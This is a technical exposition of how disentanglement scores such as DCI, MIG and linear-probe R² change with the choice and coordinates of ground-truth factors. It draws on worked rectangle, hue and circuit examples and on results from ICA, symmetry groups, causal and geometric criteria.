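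As with the cubed codes in the previous section, D and C stay at 1 if width and height are independent, but D can fall if they are correlated. Suppose the codes are w and h, and their logs each have s = 1 and a correlation of 0.5. D is 1 when the factors are w and h. When the factors are log w and log h, h gets 13% of the importance in an unpenalised linear probe for log w, and D falls to 0.44.

In the reverse case, where the codes are log w and log h and the factors are w and h, D and C stay at 1 however strong the correlation. When the codes are jointly normal, the residual from a linear regression of log h on log w is independent of w, so adding log h to the probe cannot improve its prediction of w. Whether a change of scale lowers D therefore depends on whether it is applied to the codes or the factors.

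### Angles and hue

Hue, the property that distinguishes red from yellow or blue, is circular, like the teapot's azimuth. If a code represents a circular factor with a single number that varies continuously with the factor, it must assign the same number to two different values.

A single continuous code f(θ) for an angle θ must give the same value to some pair of opposite angles. The difference f(θ) − f(θ + 180°) changes sign when θ increases by 180°, and because it varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between. To avoid this, a network must use either a code that jumps or more than one code, such as a sine and a cosine.

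The usual label for an angle also has a jump, and the experimenter chooses where it goes. Suppose a code equals the angle measured from 0° to 360°, while the dataset records it from −180° to 180°, and all angles are equally common. A linear probe then has an R² of only 0.25, although the code and the label describe the same orientation in every image. A decision tree can remove most of this error with one extra split at the point where the label jumps.

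Moving the jump can also change completeness. Suppose the codes are sin θ and cos θ, and the label runs from φ to φ + 360°. The best linear probe has weights proportional to cos φ on the sine and sin φ on the cosine, apart from sign, and its R² is 6/π² ≈ 0.61 for every φ. If the label starts at 0°, the probe uses only the sine, so completeness for this factor is 1. If it starts at 45°, the probe uses both codes equally, and completeness in a representation with ten codes is 1 − log₁₀2 ≈ 0.70.

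An experimenter could also replace the angle with two factors, its sine and its cosine. Each factor would then match one code exactly, so completeness would be 1 wherever the angle label's range started, and linear R² would rise from 0.61 to 1. But the sine and cosine are constrained to a circle, so this list has two factors for one degree of freedom.

### Colour as one factor or several

Zhu and colleagues use colour to explain why unsupervised learning cannot be expected to match a particular set of concepts. An image's colours can be described by amounts of red, green and blue (RGB) or by hue, saturation and value (HSV, where "value" means brightness), and without labels a model has no information about which description is wanted.

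Eastwood and Williams's teapot dataset uses the amounts of red, green and blue as three of its factors. One could equally describe the same teapots by their overall brightness and two colour differences, such as red minus green and red plus green minus twice blue. This change is a rotation like the one in the rectangle example, but in three dimensions. Suppose the three amounts are independent and have equal variance, and a network has one code for each. For the colour factors alone, D is 1 under the original description and about 0.13 under the new one.

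In *SCAN*, Higgins, Sonnerat and colleagues (2017) trained a β-VAE on views of simulated rooms. The wall, the floor and one object could each have any of 16 colours, and the dataset gives each surface a single colour label. The model had difficulty disentangling the colours from RGB images. Higgins and colleagues think that a β-VAE needs pixel values to change smoothly as a factor changes, but in RGB a steady change in hue makes the red, green and blue values rise and fall in turn. They therefore converted the images to HSV before training, and the model learned two codes for each surface, one for hue and one for brightness.

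The model reconstructed some red floors as magenta, which may be another effect of hue being circular. Red and magenta are neighbours on the circle of hues, but a single code has to cut the circle somewhere, and the two colours ended up at opposite ends of the code. Higgins and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation but did not test it separately.

Whether a pair of codes for a surface's hue and brightness counts as ideal depends on the labels. If each surface has a single colour label and a probe uses both codes equally, each code still matters for only one factor, but with the model's 32 codes, the completeness for that factor is 1 − log₃₂2 = 0.80. If hue and brightness were labelled separately, completeness could be 1. If the labels were the amounts of red, green and blue on each of the three surfaces, plus the object's identity, there would be ten factors. A brightness code that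 mattered equally for the three amounts on its surface would then have a disentanglement of 1 − log₁₀3 ≈ 0.52 instead of 1.

*Leveraging Color Channel Independence for Improved Unsupervised Object Detection* (2024) does report DCI scores for a more recent experiment with HSV. Jäckl, Metz and colleagues trained networks to split a picture into several vectors, called slots, ideally with one slot per object. Every network took an RGB image as input and had to reproduce it in RGB, HSV, or a combination of the two. On ClevrTex, a dataset of objects with realistic textures, the networks trained to reproduce HSV had the best disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, although disentanglement and completeness were low for every network.

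The benefit did not extend to all images. Jäckl and colleagues also measured how well the slots separated the objects, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On ClevrTex, changing the target from RGB to HSV raised this score from 72 to 87. On Clevr, which has plain objects on a grey background, it fell from 94 to 44, and the networks divided the scene into stripes instead of objects. Jäckl and colleagues suspect the jump in hue caused this drop, and matters less on ClevrTex because a textured object does not have a uniform colour.

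Higgins and colleagues changed the images that their network was trained on, and Jäckl and colleagues changed the images that theirs had to reproduce, but neither study redescribed the ground-truth factors. The factors for the DCI scores on ClevrTex were shape, size and material, whichever colour format the network used. The results suggest that the format of the data can influence what a network learns, but they do not show that hue is a better factor than red, green and blue. Changing the format produces a different network with different codes, whereas relabelling the factors changes only the score. To study the effect of the labels, one would have to score a single trained network against both lists of factors.

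### Factor lists with redundant entries

A list of factors can also describe the same thing more than once. Joshi and colleagues mention a position recorded on both a linear and a logarithmic scale as a simple case. Their resistor circuit is a less obvious one, in which two laws connect temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀))

V = IR

Here R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α measures how strongly the material's resistance depends on temperature. The four listed quantities therefore have only two degrees of freedom.

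Consider an encoder with just two codes, equal to T and I. Against the factors T and I, it has D = C = 1. Against all four, suppose that the probes are flexible enough to predict everything and that the probe for voltage uses both codes equally:

| | T | R | I | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code T | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Code I | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |

The formulas give D ≈ 0.35 and C = 0.75. Adding two names to the list of factors has cut the encoder's disentanglement score by almost two thirds, even though the encoder has lost no information and has no superfluous codes.

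Redundancy among the codes has the opposite effect. Sepliarskaia and colleagues describe rectangles of length x and width y by the four codes x, x², y and y³. Each code depends on one factor, so D is 1, but each factor is spread over two codes. If a probe uses both codes equally, C is 0.5. If the roles are swapped, so that x, x², y and y³ are the factors and x and y are the codes, D is 0.5 and C is 1.

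Joshi and colleagues show that an encoder can copy every entry of a redundant list and still get an imperfect score. In their proposition, one factor is a function of another, z₂ = f(z₁), and each code is a multiple of one factor. A probe that can learn f may predict z₂ from the first code as well as from the second, so the first code becomes important for both factors. If f is invertible, the second code also becomes important for z₁. D is then below 1, even though the encoder meets the permutation-and-rescaling ideal.

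In their experiments, MCC and linear R² stayed near 1 for such an encoder while DCI disentanglement dipped. The dip shrank as the list grew from 5 factors to 20, and more samples did not remove it. A short calculation gives the same pattern. If probes for the two related factors divide their importance evenly between the two related codes, and the other factors are unaffected, then with d factors

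D = 1 − (2/d) log_d 2

D is 0.75 for d = 4 factors, 0.83 for d = 5, 0.94 for d = 10 and 0.98 for d = 20. If the encoder drops one of the two related codes in the ten-factor case, D stays at 0.94, but completeness rises from 0.94 to 1 because each factor is now captured by a single code. D therefore cannot distinguish an encoder that keeps the duplicate code from one that leaves it out.

According to the proposition's proof, a linear probe can also avoid the problem. In the proof's example, z₁ has a standard normal distribution and z₂ = z₁³. The importance matrix is then diagonal and D = 1, and the reason given is that z₁ and z₁³ are "linearly orthogonal", i.e. uncorrelated. The conclusion is correct, but z₁ and z₁³ are correlated. Their covariance is the average of z₁⁴, which is 3 for a standard normal variable, and the variance of z₁³ is the average of z₁⁶, which is 15, so their correlation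 is 3/√15 ≈ 0.77.

The cross-weights vanish instead because the encoder supplies a code for each target that equals the target up to a constant factor. A linear probe for z₁³ can reach zero error by using the second code alone, and no other combination of the two codes does so, because z₁ and z₁³ are not multiples of each other. Adding a Lasso penalty does not change which code the probe uses. If the encoder drops the second code, a linear probe can still predict z₁³ from z₁ with R² = 9/15 = 0.6, whereas R² would be 0 if the two were uncorrelated.

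Using a linear probe does not avoid the problem in the circuit either. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the dip appears only when the probe is expressive enough to detect the relation between the factors. A linear probe can detect the relation between temperature and resistance because it is a straight line. After rescaling, the codes for T and R are identical (or exact opposites, if resistance falls as temperature rises), so many combinations of the two are equally good, and the fitting procedure determines which one the probe uses. If the probes for T and R both rely solely on the same code, D is 0.75 for an encoder that copies all four quantities.

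Voltage is harder because it depends jointly on current and resistance. Joshi and colleagues tested an encoder that leaves out a factor but keeps the two that determine it. No information is lost, but their nonlinear probe failed to find the relation, so the scores fell as if the encoder had dropped an independent factor. They conclude that no current score detects this kind of redundancy. That may be too strong for probe-based scores, because whether they detect it depends on what the probe can learn and how the factors are written. If the codes and factors are logarithms, then log V = log I + log R, and a linear probe recovers the missing log V exactly.

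## What could make one set of factors the right one

The two encoders in the rectangle example swap ranks when area and aspect ratio replace width and height as the factors. If one of these pairs were correct, the ranking based on the other would be a mistake. Researchers have tried to identify the correct factors from the statistics of the data, the transformations a scene allows, causal structure and the distances between images. A more modest answer is that the right factors are the ones a user wants.

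### Statistical independence

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) looks for factors that vary independently of one another. Its linear version assumes that the observed data X have the form

X = AZ + μ

where Z holds the independent factors (the "sources"), A is an unknown mixing matrix and μ is a constant shift. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that if A is invertible and no source is Gaussian (normally distributed), the distribution of X determines the sources up to their order, scale, sign and offset. Those ambiguities are unavoidable, since A and μ can absorb any such change.

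The result goes back to a theorem that Georges Darmois and V. P. Skitovich proved independently in the early 1950s. It concerns two weighted sums of the same independent variables:

L₁ = a₁Z₁ + … + aₙZₙ

L₂ = b₁Z₁ + … + bₙZₙ

If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian. Suppose an algorithm unmixes the data into n independent variables, each a weighted sum of the true sources. If no source is Gaussian, no source can appear in two of the sums, so each sum contains exactly one source and the algorithm has found the original axes. This also holds if one source is Gaussian, and *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) states the condition as at most one Gaussian source.

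Suppose log w and log h are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. When their sum, log A, is close to its maximum of 2, both must be close to 1, so their difference, log r, must be close to 0. When log A is 0, log r can be anything from −2 to 2. Area and ratio are therefore dependent, so width and height are the better choice under the independence criterion. An algorithm can find the width and height axes by searching for the least Gaussian directions, because a sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, more Gaussian than the variables themselves (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*). Excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is 0 for a Gaussian, is −1.2 for log w and log h here but only −0.6 for log A and log r.

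This fails if log w and log h are Gaussian with equal variance. As with the rotated room colours in the previous section, log A and log r are then also independent. After rescaling log w and log h to mean 0 and variance 1, their joint density is proportional to e^(−(x² + y²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation preserves that distance. Statisticians have long known this problem in factor analysis as "factor rotation".

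Even when independence does fix the axes, which axes it selects depends on the sample of rectangles. The covariance of log A and log r is var(log w) − var(log h), which is zero whenever the two variances are equal, however strongly log w and log h are correlated. Width and height will usually be correlated in a collection of small and large objects. If their logs are also jointly normal with equal variances, area and ratio are independent but width and height are not. The same test can therefore select width and height for one collection of rectangles and area and ratio for another.

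Independence also leaves the scale of each factor open. If w is independent of h, so is log w.

### Nonlinear mixtures

Images are not linear mixtures of their factors, and the guarantee does not hold without linearity. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; journal version 1999) that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function can be any function.

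The *Darmois construction* is one way to build such solutions, and *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) uses it to produce counterexamples. The construction replaces the first observed variable with its percentile, and each later variable with its percentile among cases that share the same values of all the earlier ones. The resulting variables are uniform and independent, whatever the data were.

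For example, let width and height be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and start from the area. The two new variables are

u₁ = A(1 − ln A)

u₂ = ln(w/A) / ln(1/A)

Here u₁ is the share of rectangles with a smaller area, and u₂ is the share of rectangles *of the same area* that are narrower. A rectangle 0.8 wide and 0.5 high has area 0.4, which gives u₁ = 0.77 and u₂ = 0.76. Among rectangles of equal area, wider ones have a larger aspect ratio, so u₂ is also the percentile of aspect ratio within that group. Area and this relative aspect ratio are therefore independent, just as width and height are. Starting from another property of the rectangle would produce another independent pair. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this consequence absurd, because independence alone would let any observed variable count as an independent component.

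Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of this result aimed at disentanglement. Take two or more independent factors that have a probability density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions that turn them into new variables with exactly the same joint distribution, although each new variable depends on every old one. Their construction has five steps:

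1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard normal variable.
3. Multiply these values by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. They remain independent standard normals, for the reason given above.
4. Convert the results back into percentiles.
5. Convert each percentile back to the original scale of its factor.

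The table applies this to two rectangles, with a rotation of 45 degrees and with width and height uniform between 0 and 10.

| Step | 8 wide, 5 high | 8 wide, 8 high |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Percentiles | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| 2. Normal values | 0.84, 0 | 0.84, 0.84 |
| 3. Rotated | 0.60, −0.60 | 1.19, 0 |
| 4. Percentiles | 0.72, 0.28 | 0.88, 0.50 |
| 5. New factors | 7.2, 2.8 | 8.8, 5.0 |

The two rectangles differ only in height, but both new factors differ. A drawing program could take the new factors as its settings, undo the five steps and draw the rectangle. It would produce the same images with the same frequencies as a program that takes width and height. The images alone don't determine which program made them, so whatever a method learns from only the images has to be entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets of factors.

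Locatello and colleagues argue that learning disentangled representations may still work in practice, but that it needs assumptions built into the model that suit the data. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to select the good models without ground-truth labels.

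Side information can remove the spurious solutions. Hyvärinen and colleagues review results for time series and for data with an observed *auxiliary variable*, such as a class label, that changes the distributions of the factors while leaving them independent within each class. Suppose the Gaussian rectangles come in two classes, and log w and log h have equal variances in the first class but different variances in the second. Then log A and log r are independent in the first class but correlated in the second, so only log w and log h are independent in both. Time order helps in a similar way. If width changes slowly and height quickly, the area at one moment is correlated with the aspect ratio at the next, while width and height remain unrelated at every delay.

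Both remedies assume that the true factors are the ones that stay independent within every class or at every delay. This is a stronger assumption than independence in the pooled data, and it is still an assumption about how the data arose.

### Symmetry

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, start from transformations instead of variables. Their example is an object on a grid that can move horizontally or vertically and change colour in steps around a circle of hues. An object that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the opposite side, so repeating any movement eventually returns the object to where it started.

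These transformations form a *group*, which means that one can combine any two of them and undo each one. The group splits into three subgroups: horizontal moves, vertical moves and hue changes. Each subgroup alters one aspect of the scene and leaves the others alone. Higgins and colleagues call a representation disentangled *with respect to this decomposition* if it meets two conditions:

- Transforming the scene and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying a corresponding transformation to the codes. Mathematicians call this *equivariance*.
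- The representation splits into subspaces, each of which changes under one subgroup only.

In the *linear* version, each transformation must also multiply the vector of codes by a matrix. With N positions and N hues, a sine and a cosine can represent each of the three properties. A step to the right then rotates the first pair of codes by 360/N degrees and leaves the other four unchanged.

This definition resolves some of the earlier difficulties with coordinates. Hue can occupy two codes without penalty, so it needs no artificial jump. The choice of axes inside a subspace doesn't matter, and Higgins and colleagues allow the colour subspace either a single hue coordinate or several RGB coordinates. The subspaces also need not line up with individual codes. Multiplying a linearly disentangled representation by any invertible matrix moves the subspaces, but the new representation still satisfies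 the linear definition, even though the same change can take a DCI disentanglement score from 1 to 0.

The definition also rules out some lists of factors, such as one that describes an object's orientation by separate rotations about three axes. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then 90 degrees about another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order. The group of 3D rotations therefore does not split into these three subgroups, and a disentangled representation has to encode orientation in a single subspace.

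Rectangles are a harder case for the definition because their symmetries split in more than one way. The group of stretches that multiply the width by a factor a and the height by a factor b splits into width stretches and height stretches. It also splits into enlargements, which multiply both sides by s, and squeezes, which multiply the width by t and divide the height by t. Every stretch combines exactly one enlargement with exactly one squeeze, where s = √(ab) and t = √(a/b). For example, doubling the width alone combines an enlargement by √2 with a squeeze by √2. Both splits satisfy every condition, so symmetry gives no reason to prefer width and height to area and aspect ratio.

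Higgins and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their own grid. Its group can also split into position and colour, with position as a single subspace, or into subgroups that mix position with colour. For instance, if there are as many hues as columns, the move "one step right and one step round the hue circle" generates a subgroup that can replace the horizontal moves. The variables that match this split are horizontal position, vertical position, and hue minus horizontal position. They regard such a split as possible but not "natural", a word that philosophers also use for properties they consider especially suited to describing the world. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a natural decomposition and leave finding it to future work.

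Their example of a further split does not work. They suggest splitting the moves along an axis with four positions into two smaller subgroups, but the only subgroup between doing nothing and the full set of moves is "stay or jump two places", so there is no second subgroup to pair it with. Six positions would work, because combining jumps of two with jumps of three produces every move exactly once.

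### Measuring linear symmetry-based disentanglement

*Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues, 2020) turned the linear definition into a score, D_LSBD, for which 0 is the best value. Suppose an encoder places an aeroplane at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) as the aeroplane turns in steps of 90 degrees. Since we know how far it has turned in each image, we can turn each code vector back by the same angle. All four then land on (1, 0), which shows that the encoder is equivariant. If they had landed in different places, their average squared distance from their mean would measure how far the encoder is from being equivariant.

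With several subgroups, the computation for each one is:

1. For every image, subtract the average of the codes over all transformations in that subgroup. This removes the part of the representation that the subgroup does not affect.
2. Use principal components analysis to find the plane in which the remaining codes vary most.
3. Turn each point back by its known angle times a whole number, and choose the whole number that brings the points closest together.
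4. Take the average squared distance from the mean.

The final score is the average over the subgroups. Rotating the whole representation doesn't change the score, because step 2 finds the plane wherever it lies. Stretching a circle into an ellipse raises this practical score, even though the formal definition permits the stretching.

Tonnaer and colleagues compared D_LSBD with the standard scores on several datasets. One dataset, Arrow, shows an arrow that rotates and changes hue. The table gives averages over ten runs for an ordinary VAE and for LSBD-VAE, their own model, which they trained with labels for the transformations between pairs of images. The BetaVAE score is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts which factor stayed fixed within a batch of images. Modularity measures whether each code shares information with only one factor.

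| Score | Best value | VAE | LSBD-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modularity | 1 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| SAP | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| MIG | 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| D_LSBD | 0 | 1.32 | 0.00 |

The BetaVAE score does not distinguish the two models and modularity barely does, while D_LSBD separates them completely. Because the factors are circular, SAP and MIG stay near zero for both models, as MIG did for the teapot angles. The DCI score of 0.44 is more surprising, since DCI disentanglement allows a factor to use several codes. Tonnaer and colleagues attribute the score to their boosted trees, which predict circular factors poorly and so spread importance over irrelevant codes.

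A good D_LSBD does not show that the chosen decomposition is the right one, because the computation takes the group and its decomposition as inputs. Tonnaer and colleagues did not use the standard disentanglement datasets because, in their view, those datasets lack a clear group structure. Training also needs information that images alone do not contain. On Arrow, the model reached a score of zero (lower is better) with 768 labelled pairs, which covered 37.5% of the images.

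### Causal structure

Another proposal is that factors should be variables that one can intervene on separately. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and lets everything else follow by its usual laws. This test rejects redundant lists such as the four quantities of the resistor circuit, because nobody can change a given resistor's resistance while holding its temperature fixed. It still permits more than one short list. If the power supply holds the current constant, the variables to set are temperature and current, which determine the voltage; if it holds the voltage constant, they are temperature and voltage, which determine the current.

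Width and height might seem to pass the test better than area and aspect ratio. If width and height are the variables we can set, then "make the area 8" is an ambiguous instruction for a rectangle 4 wide and 1 high. We could double the width or the height, but only doubling the width would stop the rectangle from fitting through a gap 5 wide. Area looks like a consequence of the two sides, not something we can set directly.

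But the argument works equally well in reverse. If we can set only size and shape, then "make the width 8" is ambiguous, because we could enlarge the rectangle or flatten it. Which pair of factors is right depends on the process that makes the rectangles. Moving one fence of a rectangular field changes only its width. Zooming in on a photograph changes its size but not its shape, and rolling out dough of constant thickness into a longer, narrower strip changes its shape but not its area. The causal criterion therefore gives a definite answer when such a process exists and someone knows what it is, and that answer can differ from one set of rectangles to another.

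Even then, describing a rectangle's effects may require different variables from describing its causes. The weight of a metal sheet depends on its area, however the factory cut it, and whether the sheet fits into a slot depends on its width.

The criterion adds little for synthetic images, because the causes are the settings of the drawing program, and a programmer could have used either pair, or even the scrambled pair in the five-step construction. Locatello and colleagues point out that infinitely many generative models produce the same distribution of images, and any of them could be the true causal one. Without interventions, identifying the causal model again requires assumptions about distributions. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if two variables are Gaussian and linearly related, the data fit "x causes y" and "y causes x" equally well, but if the variables are non-Gaussian, the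 data can show the direction.

Higgins and colleagues suggest that an agent could find useful decompositions by acting. Gravity, for example, affects vertical movement differently from horizontal movement, so an agent that moves objects could learn to separate the two. This is the most promising way to get from symmetry to a particular set of factors, since it tests which changes can occur independently in the world. However, the result depends on what the agent can do. A robot that can push one side of a rectangle would discover width, while a camera that can only zoom would discover size.

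### Distances between data points

A geometric criterion compares how far the data move when each factor changes. If equal steps in different factors move an image by equal distances in perpendicular directions, a representation that preserves distances recovers the factors up to a rotation. ICA may then be able to determine that rotation. Combining ICA with the geometric criterion avoids the five-step construction, which normally distorts distances. The combination still fails for Gaussian factors, because rotating them changes neither the distances nor the distribution.

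*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two things that such an argument could establish. *Statistical identifiability* means that independent training runs produce the same representation up to a simple transformation. *Structural identifiability* means that the representation matches the hidden variables that generated the data. The paper proves that if the later part of a network nearly preserves distances and the network's outputs are identifiable, then the internal representations from two runs agree up to a small error and a rotation, reflection or shift. ICA reduces the remaining transformation to reordering the axes and changing their signs. Concluding that these axes are also the true factors requires a similar assumption about the process that generated the data, because different runs can agree on axes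 that don't match those factors.

Pixel distances give no reason to prefer either description of a rectangle. Making a white rectangle on a black background 1% wider adds a thin strip at the side, and making it 1% taller adds one at the top. These changes are perpendicular in pixel space because the strips share no pixels, and equally large because each strip has 1% of the rectangle's area. Enlarging the rectangle adds both strips, while squeezing it adds one and removes the other. Enlarging and squeezing are also equally large, because each involves both strips, and perpendicular, because the strips' contributions cancel when the two changes are multiplied pixel by pixel and summed (ignoring the tiny corner).

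The match between pixel distances and factors may also explain part of autoencoders' success on benchmarks. Michlo, Klein and James (2023), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, note that a VAE adds noise to its codes during training, so the decoder sometimes reconstructs one image as another whose code lies nearby. These mistakes add least to the reconstruction loss when neighbouring codes belong to images with similar pixels. In common benchmarks such as 3D Shapes, images that are close in a ground-truth factor also tend to have similar pixels, so Michlo and colleagues conclude that VAEs disentangle these datasets by accident.

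To test this, Michlo and colleagues built a dataset called XYSquares, in which three squares of different colours move over a grid. Each square is 8 pixels wide and moves in steps of 8 pixels, so its old and new positions never overlap. Moving a square changes 128 pixel values, whether it moves one step or seven. A person would immediately name six factors, the horizontal and vertical positions of the three squares, but pixel distances contain no information about the order of the positions. Standard VAE methods failed to disentangle this dataset. When the researchers changed the measure of reconstruction error to reflect how far a square had moved, the methods could capture the factors. The factors and the images were the same in both cases, so the difference in results came from the choice of distance.

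Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, show that even independent factors can have an uneven geometry. Their example is an object whose hue and size vary independently. Changing the hue affects every pixel of the object, so the distance this produces grows in proportion to the object's size s. Changing the size affects only pixels near the boundary, so that distance grows like √s. When the object is four times as large, a hue step is therefore twice as large relative to a size step. Rescaling hue and size separately cannot remove this unevenness, because the effect of a hue change depends on the object's current size.

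FactoMap arranges prototype images on a lattice whose shape fits the geometry of the factors. For hue and size the lattice is a cone: hue runs around it, and the circumference grows with size. Training moves the prototype most similar to each image towards that image, and moves its neighbours on the lattice by less. The information shared between the lattice coordinate for hue and the true hue was 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 for the best single code of a β-VAE. The β-VAE did better on size, with 0.87 against 0.78. Changing its hue code took an object through only part of the colour circle, and which part depended on the starting image.

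FactoMap is trained without the hue or size of any image, but Gupta and colleagues choose the cone in advance. They already know that one factor is circular, that another has two ends, and how the first varies with the second. The experiment shows that a representation with the right shape can follow a given pair of factors more closely, but not that distances alone would have led anyone to that pair.

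### Human purpose

The right factors could also be whichever ones someone needs, with no set privileged over the others. Michlo and colleagues describe the ground-truth factors of benchmarks as subjective, and Higgins and colleagues accept that different tasks may favour different decompositions. Someone who wants to find a forest does not need a separate variable for each tree. A shipping company that checks whether parcels fit through a hatch needs width and height, while a newspaper that prices advertisements by the square centimetre needs area.

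On this view, a disentanglement score measures how closely a network's representation matches the factors someone asked for. A low score does not show that the network has missed the structure of its data, because it may have organised the same information in another useful way. Scores computed against different lists of factors are also not comparable.

One can abuse a disentanglement score by using a representation's own codes as the factors, since any representation with distinct, informative codes is then perfectly disentangled. The score is therefore informative only if the factors are chosen independently of the network being tested. A benchmark meets this condition because its factors are fixed before training. So does a designer who asks for separate sliders for width and height before seeing any model.

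With that condition in place, agreement with a request is worth measuring. If each of the designer's two sliders changes both sides of the rectangle, the model has failed at its task, whatever the merits of area and ratio. A request also specifies how to label the images, and labels for even some of them can distinguish between generators that produce identical data. Once a user has named a purpose, researchers can check whether the representation serves it, which is a more direct test than any score. Locatello and colleagues similarly ask researchers to demonstrate the practical benefit of the particular kind of disentanglement they enforce.

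Some lists of factors are unsuitable whatever the purpose, because no model can represent them as requested. For example, a single continuous code cannot represent the full circle of hues, and 3D rotations about three axes cannot have separate subspaces. But width and height are a reasonable pair to request, and so are area and aspect ratio. If a model's users might want either pair, its developers should score it against both and publish both results.

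## Is linear decodability coordinate-free?

Rotating the rectangle's factors cut the DCI disentanglement score from 1 to 0 but left linear R² at 1. R² stayed at 1 only because the codes contained both factors exactly. When a probe makes errors, its score can depend heavily on which variables are used to describe the target.

Linear decodability is coordinate-free in the limited sense that an invertible affine change to the codes doesn't alter the best score of an unpenalised linear probe. A nonlinear change to the codes can lower the score. If the target is a single variable, changing its unit or zero point leaves R² the same, but other changes to the target may alter it.

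### Changing the codes

Let c be the list of codes and c′ = Mc + t a new list, where M is an invertible matrix and t a constant shift. A linear probe with weights a and constant b predicts

a·c + b = a·M⁻¹(c′ − t) + b

The right-hand side is an affine function of c′, so a linear probe on the new codes can make exactly the same predictions. The same argument works in reverse, so the best R² or accuracy is the same for both lists.

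*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) gives a geometric version of this proof. The codes form a table with one row per input and one column per code, with each column's mean subtracted. Least squares projects the target onto the space that the columns span, and an invertible mixture of the columns spans the same space.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the invariance covers shifts only if the probe has a constant term b. Suppose three rectangles have widths 1, 2 and 3, and the only code equals the width. A probe without a constant term has an R² of 1, but if we add 5 to the code, its best possible R² is 0.50.

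The proof also concerns the best possible probe, which a small sample may not determine. With more codes than training examples, many probes fit the training data perfectly, and software often returns the one with the smallest weights. Which probe that is depends on the coordinates, so changing them can change the score on new inputs.

A nonlinear change can reduce linear decodability more, even with unlimited data. Let the codes be two independent standard normal variables x and y, and replace the second code by y + x². We can invert this change by subtracting the square of the first code. But the new code has variance 3, of which y contributes 1, and x is uncorrelated with y. The linear R² for y therefore falls from 1 to 1/3. If we add 5x² instead, it falls to 1/51, or about 0.02.

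Even an affine change of variables can alter the angle between a probe's weights and other directions in the representation. Suppose we replace the codes (x, y) by (x, y + 3x). A probe for x has weights (1, 0) before and after the change. Raising x by one unit while holding y fixed moves the codes by (1, 0) before the change, but by (1, 3) after it. The cosine between the probe's weights and this movement drops from 1 to 0.32. Yao and colleagues object that researchers often treat probe weights and movements of the codes as interchangeable because both are lists of the same length.

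They also sort common measurements by the largest class of coordinate changes that leaves each one unchanged. The table gives some of their entries, along with two probe scores.

| Changes to the codes | What they preserve |
|---|---|
| All invertible affine maps | The number of dimensions the codes fill; the score of an unpenalised linear probe with a constant |
| Rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling | Cosines between directions; which inputs are nearest neighbours |
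| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Distances; the score of a ridge probe |

### Penalties on the weights

Researchers often penalise large weights to stop a probe from fitting noise. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the mean squared error. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, note that shifts and rotations do not affect the accuracy of a ridge probe with a constant. Rescaling does affect it. If the target z has variance 1 and the only code is αz, the ridge weight is α/(α² + λ), which gives

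R² = 1 − (λ / (α² + λ))²

With λ = 0.01, R² is 0.9999 for α = 1, 0.75 for α = 0.1 and 0.02 for α = 0.01, although the code determines z exactly in all three cases.

Rescaling every code to variance 1 solves this problem, but not the one caused by mixing. If we replace the independent codes x and y with x and x + 0.1y, and rescale both to variance 1, the probe can still recover y from the difference between the two nearly identical codes, but it needs weights of about 10 and −10. With λ = 0.01, the R² for y falls from 0.9999 to 0.55.

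The Lasso is sensitive even to rotations. Suppose there are 100 independent codes with variance 1, the target equals one of them, and the penalty shrinks every weight toward zero by 0.1. The probe puts a weight of 0.9 on that code and has an R² of 0.99. If we rotate the codes so that the target is spread evenly over all 100, each code needs a weight of 0.1. The penalty shrinks all of these weights to zero, so R² is 0.

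Keeping only the main principal components before probing also breaks affine invariance, because rescaling the codes changes which directions have the most variance. Yao and colleagues criticise SVCCA, a method for comparing networks, for this reason.

*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) restores the invariance by transforming the penalty together with the codes. Another option is to penalise the variance of the probe's predictions instead of the size of its weights, since the predictions do not depend on the coordinates. Harvey and colleagues show that this choice also distinguishes two popular measures of similarity between networks, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA). Both can be computed by averaging, over many random targets, how well the best linear readouts from the two networks agree, but CCA penalises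 the size of the readouts' predictions, while CKA penalises the size of their weights.

A penalty on the weights can be meaningful. Harvey and colleagues interpret it as reflecting the resources a brain needs to build and maintain strong synapses. If a decoder can only use small weights, a variable encoded at a hundredth of the usual scale really is harder to read.

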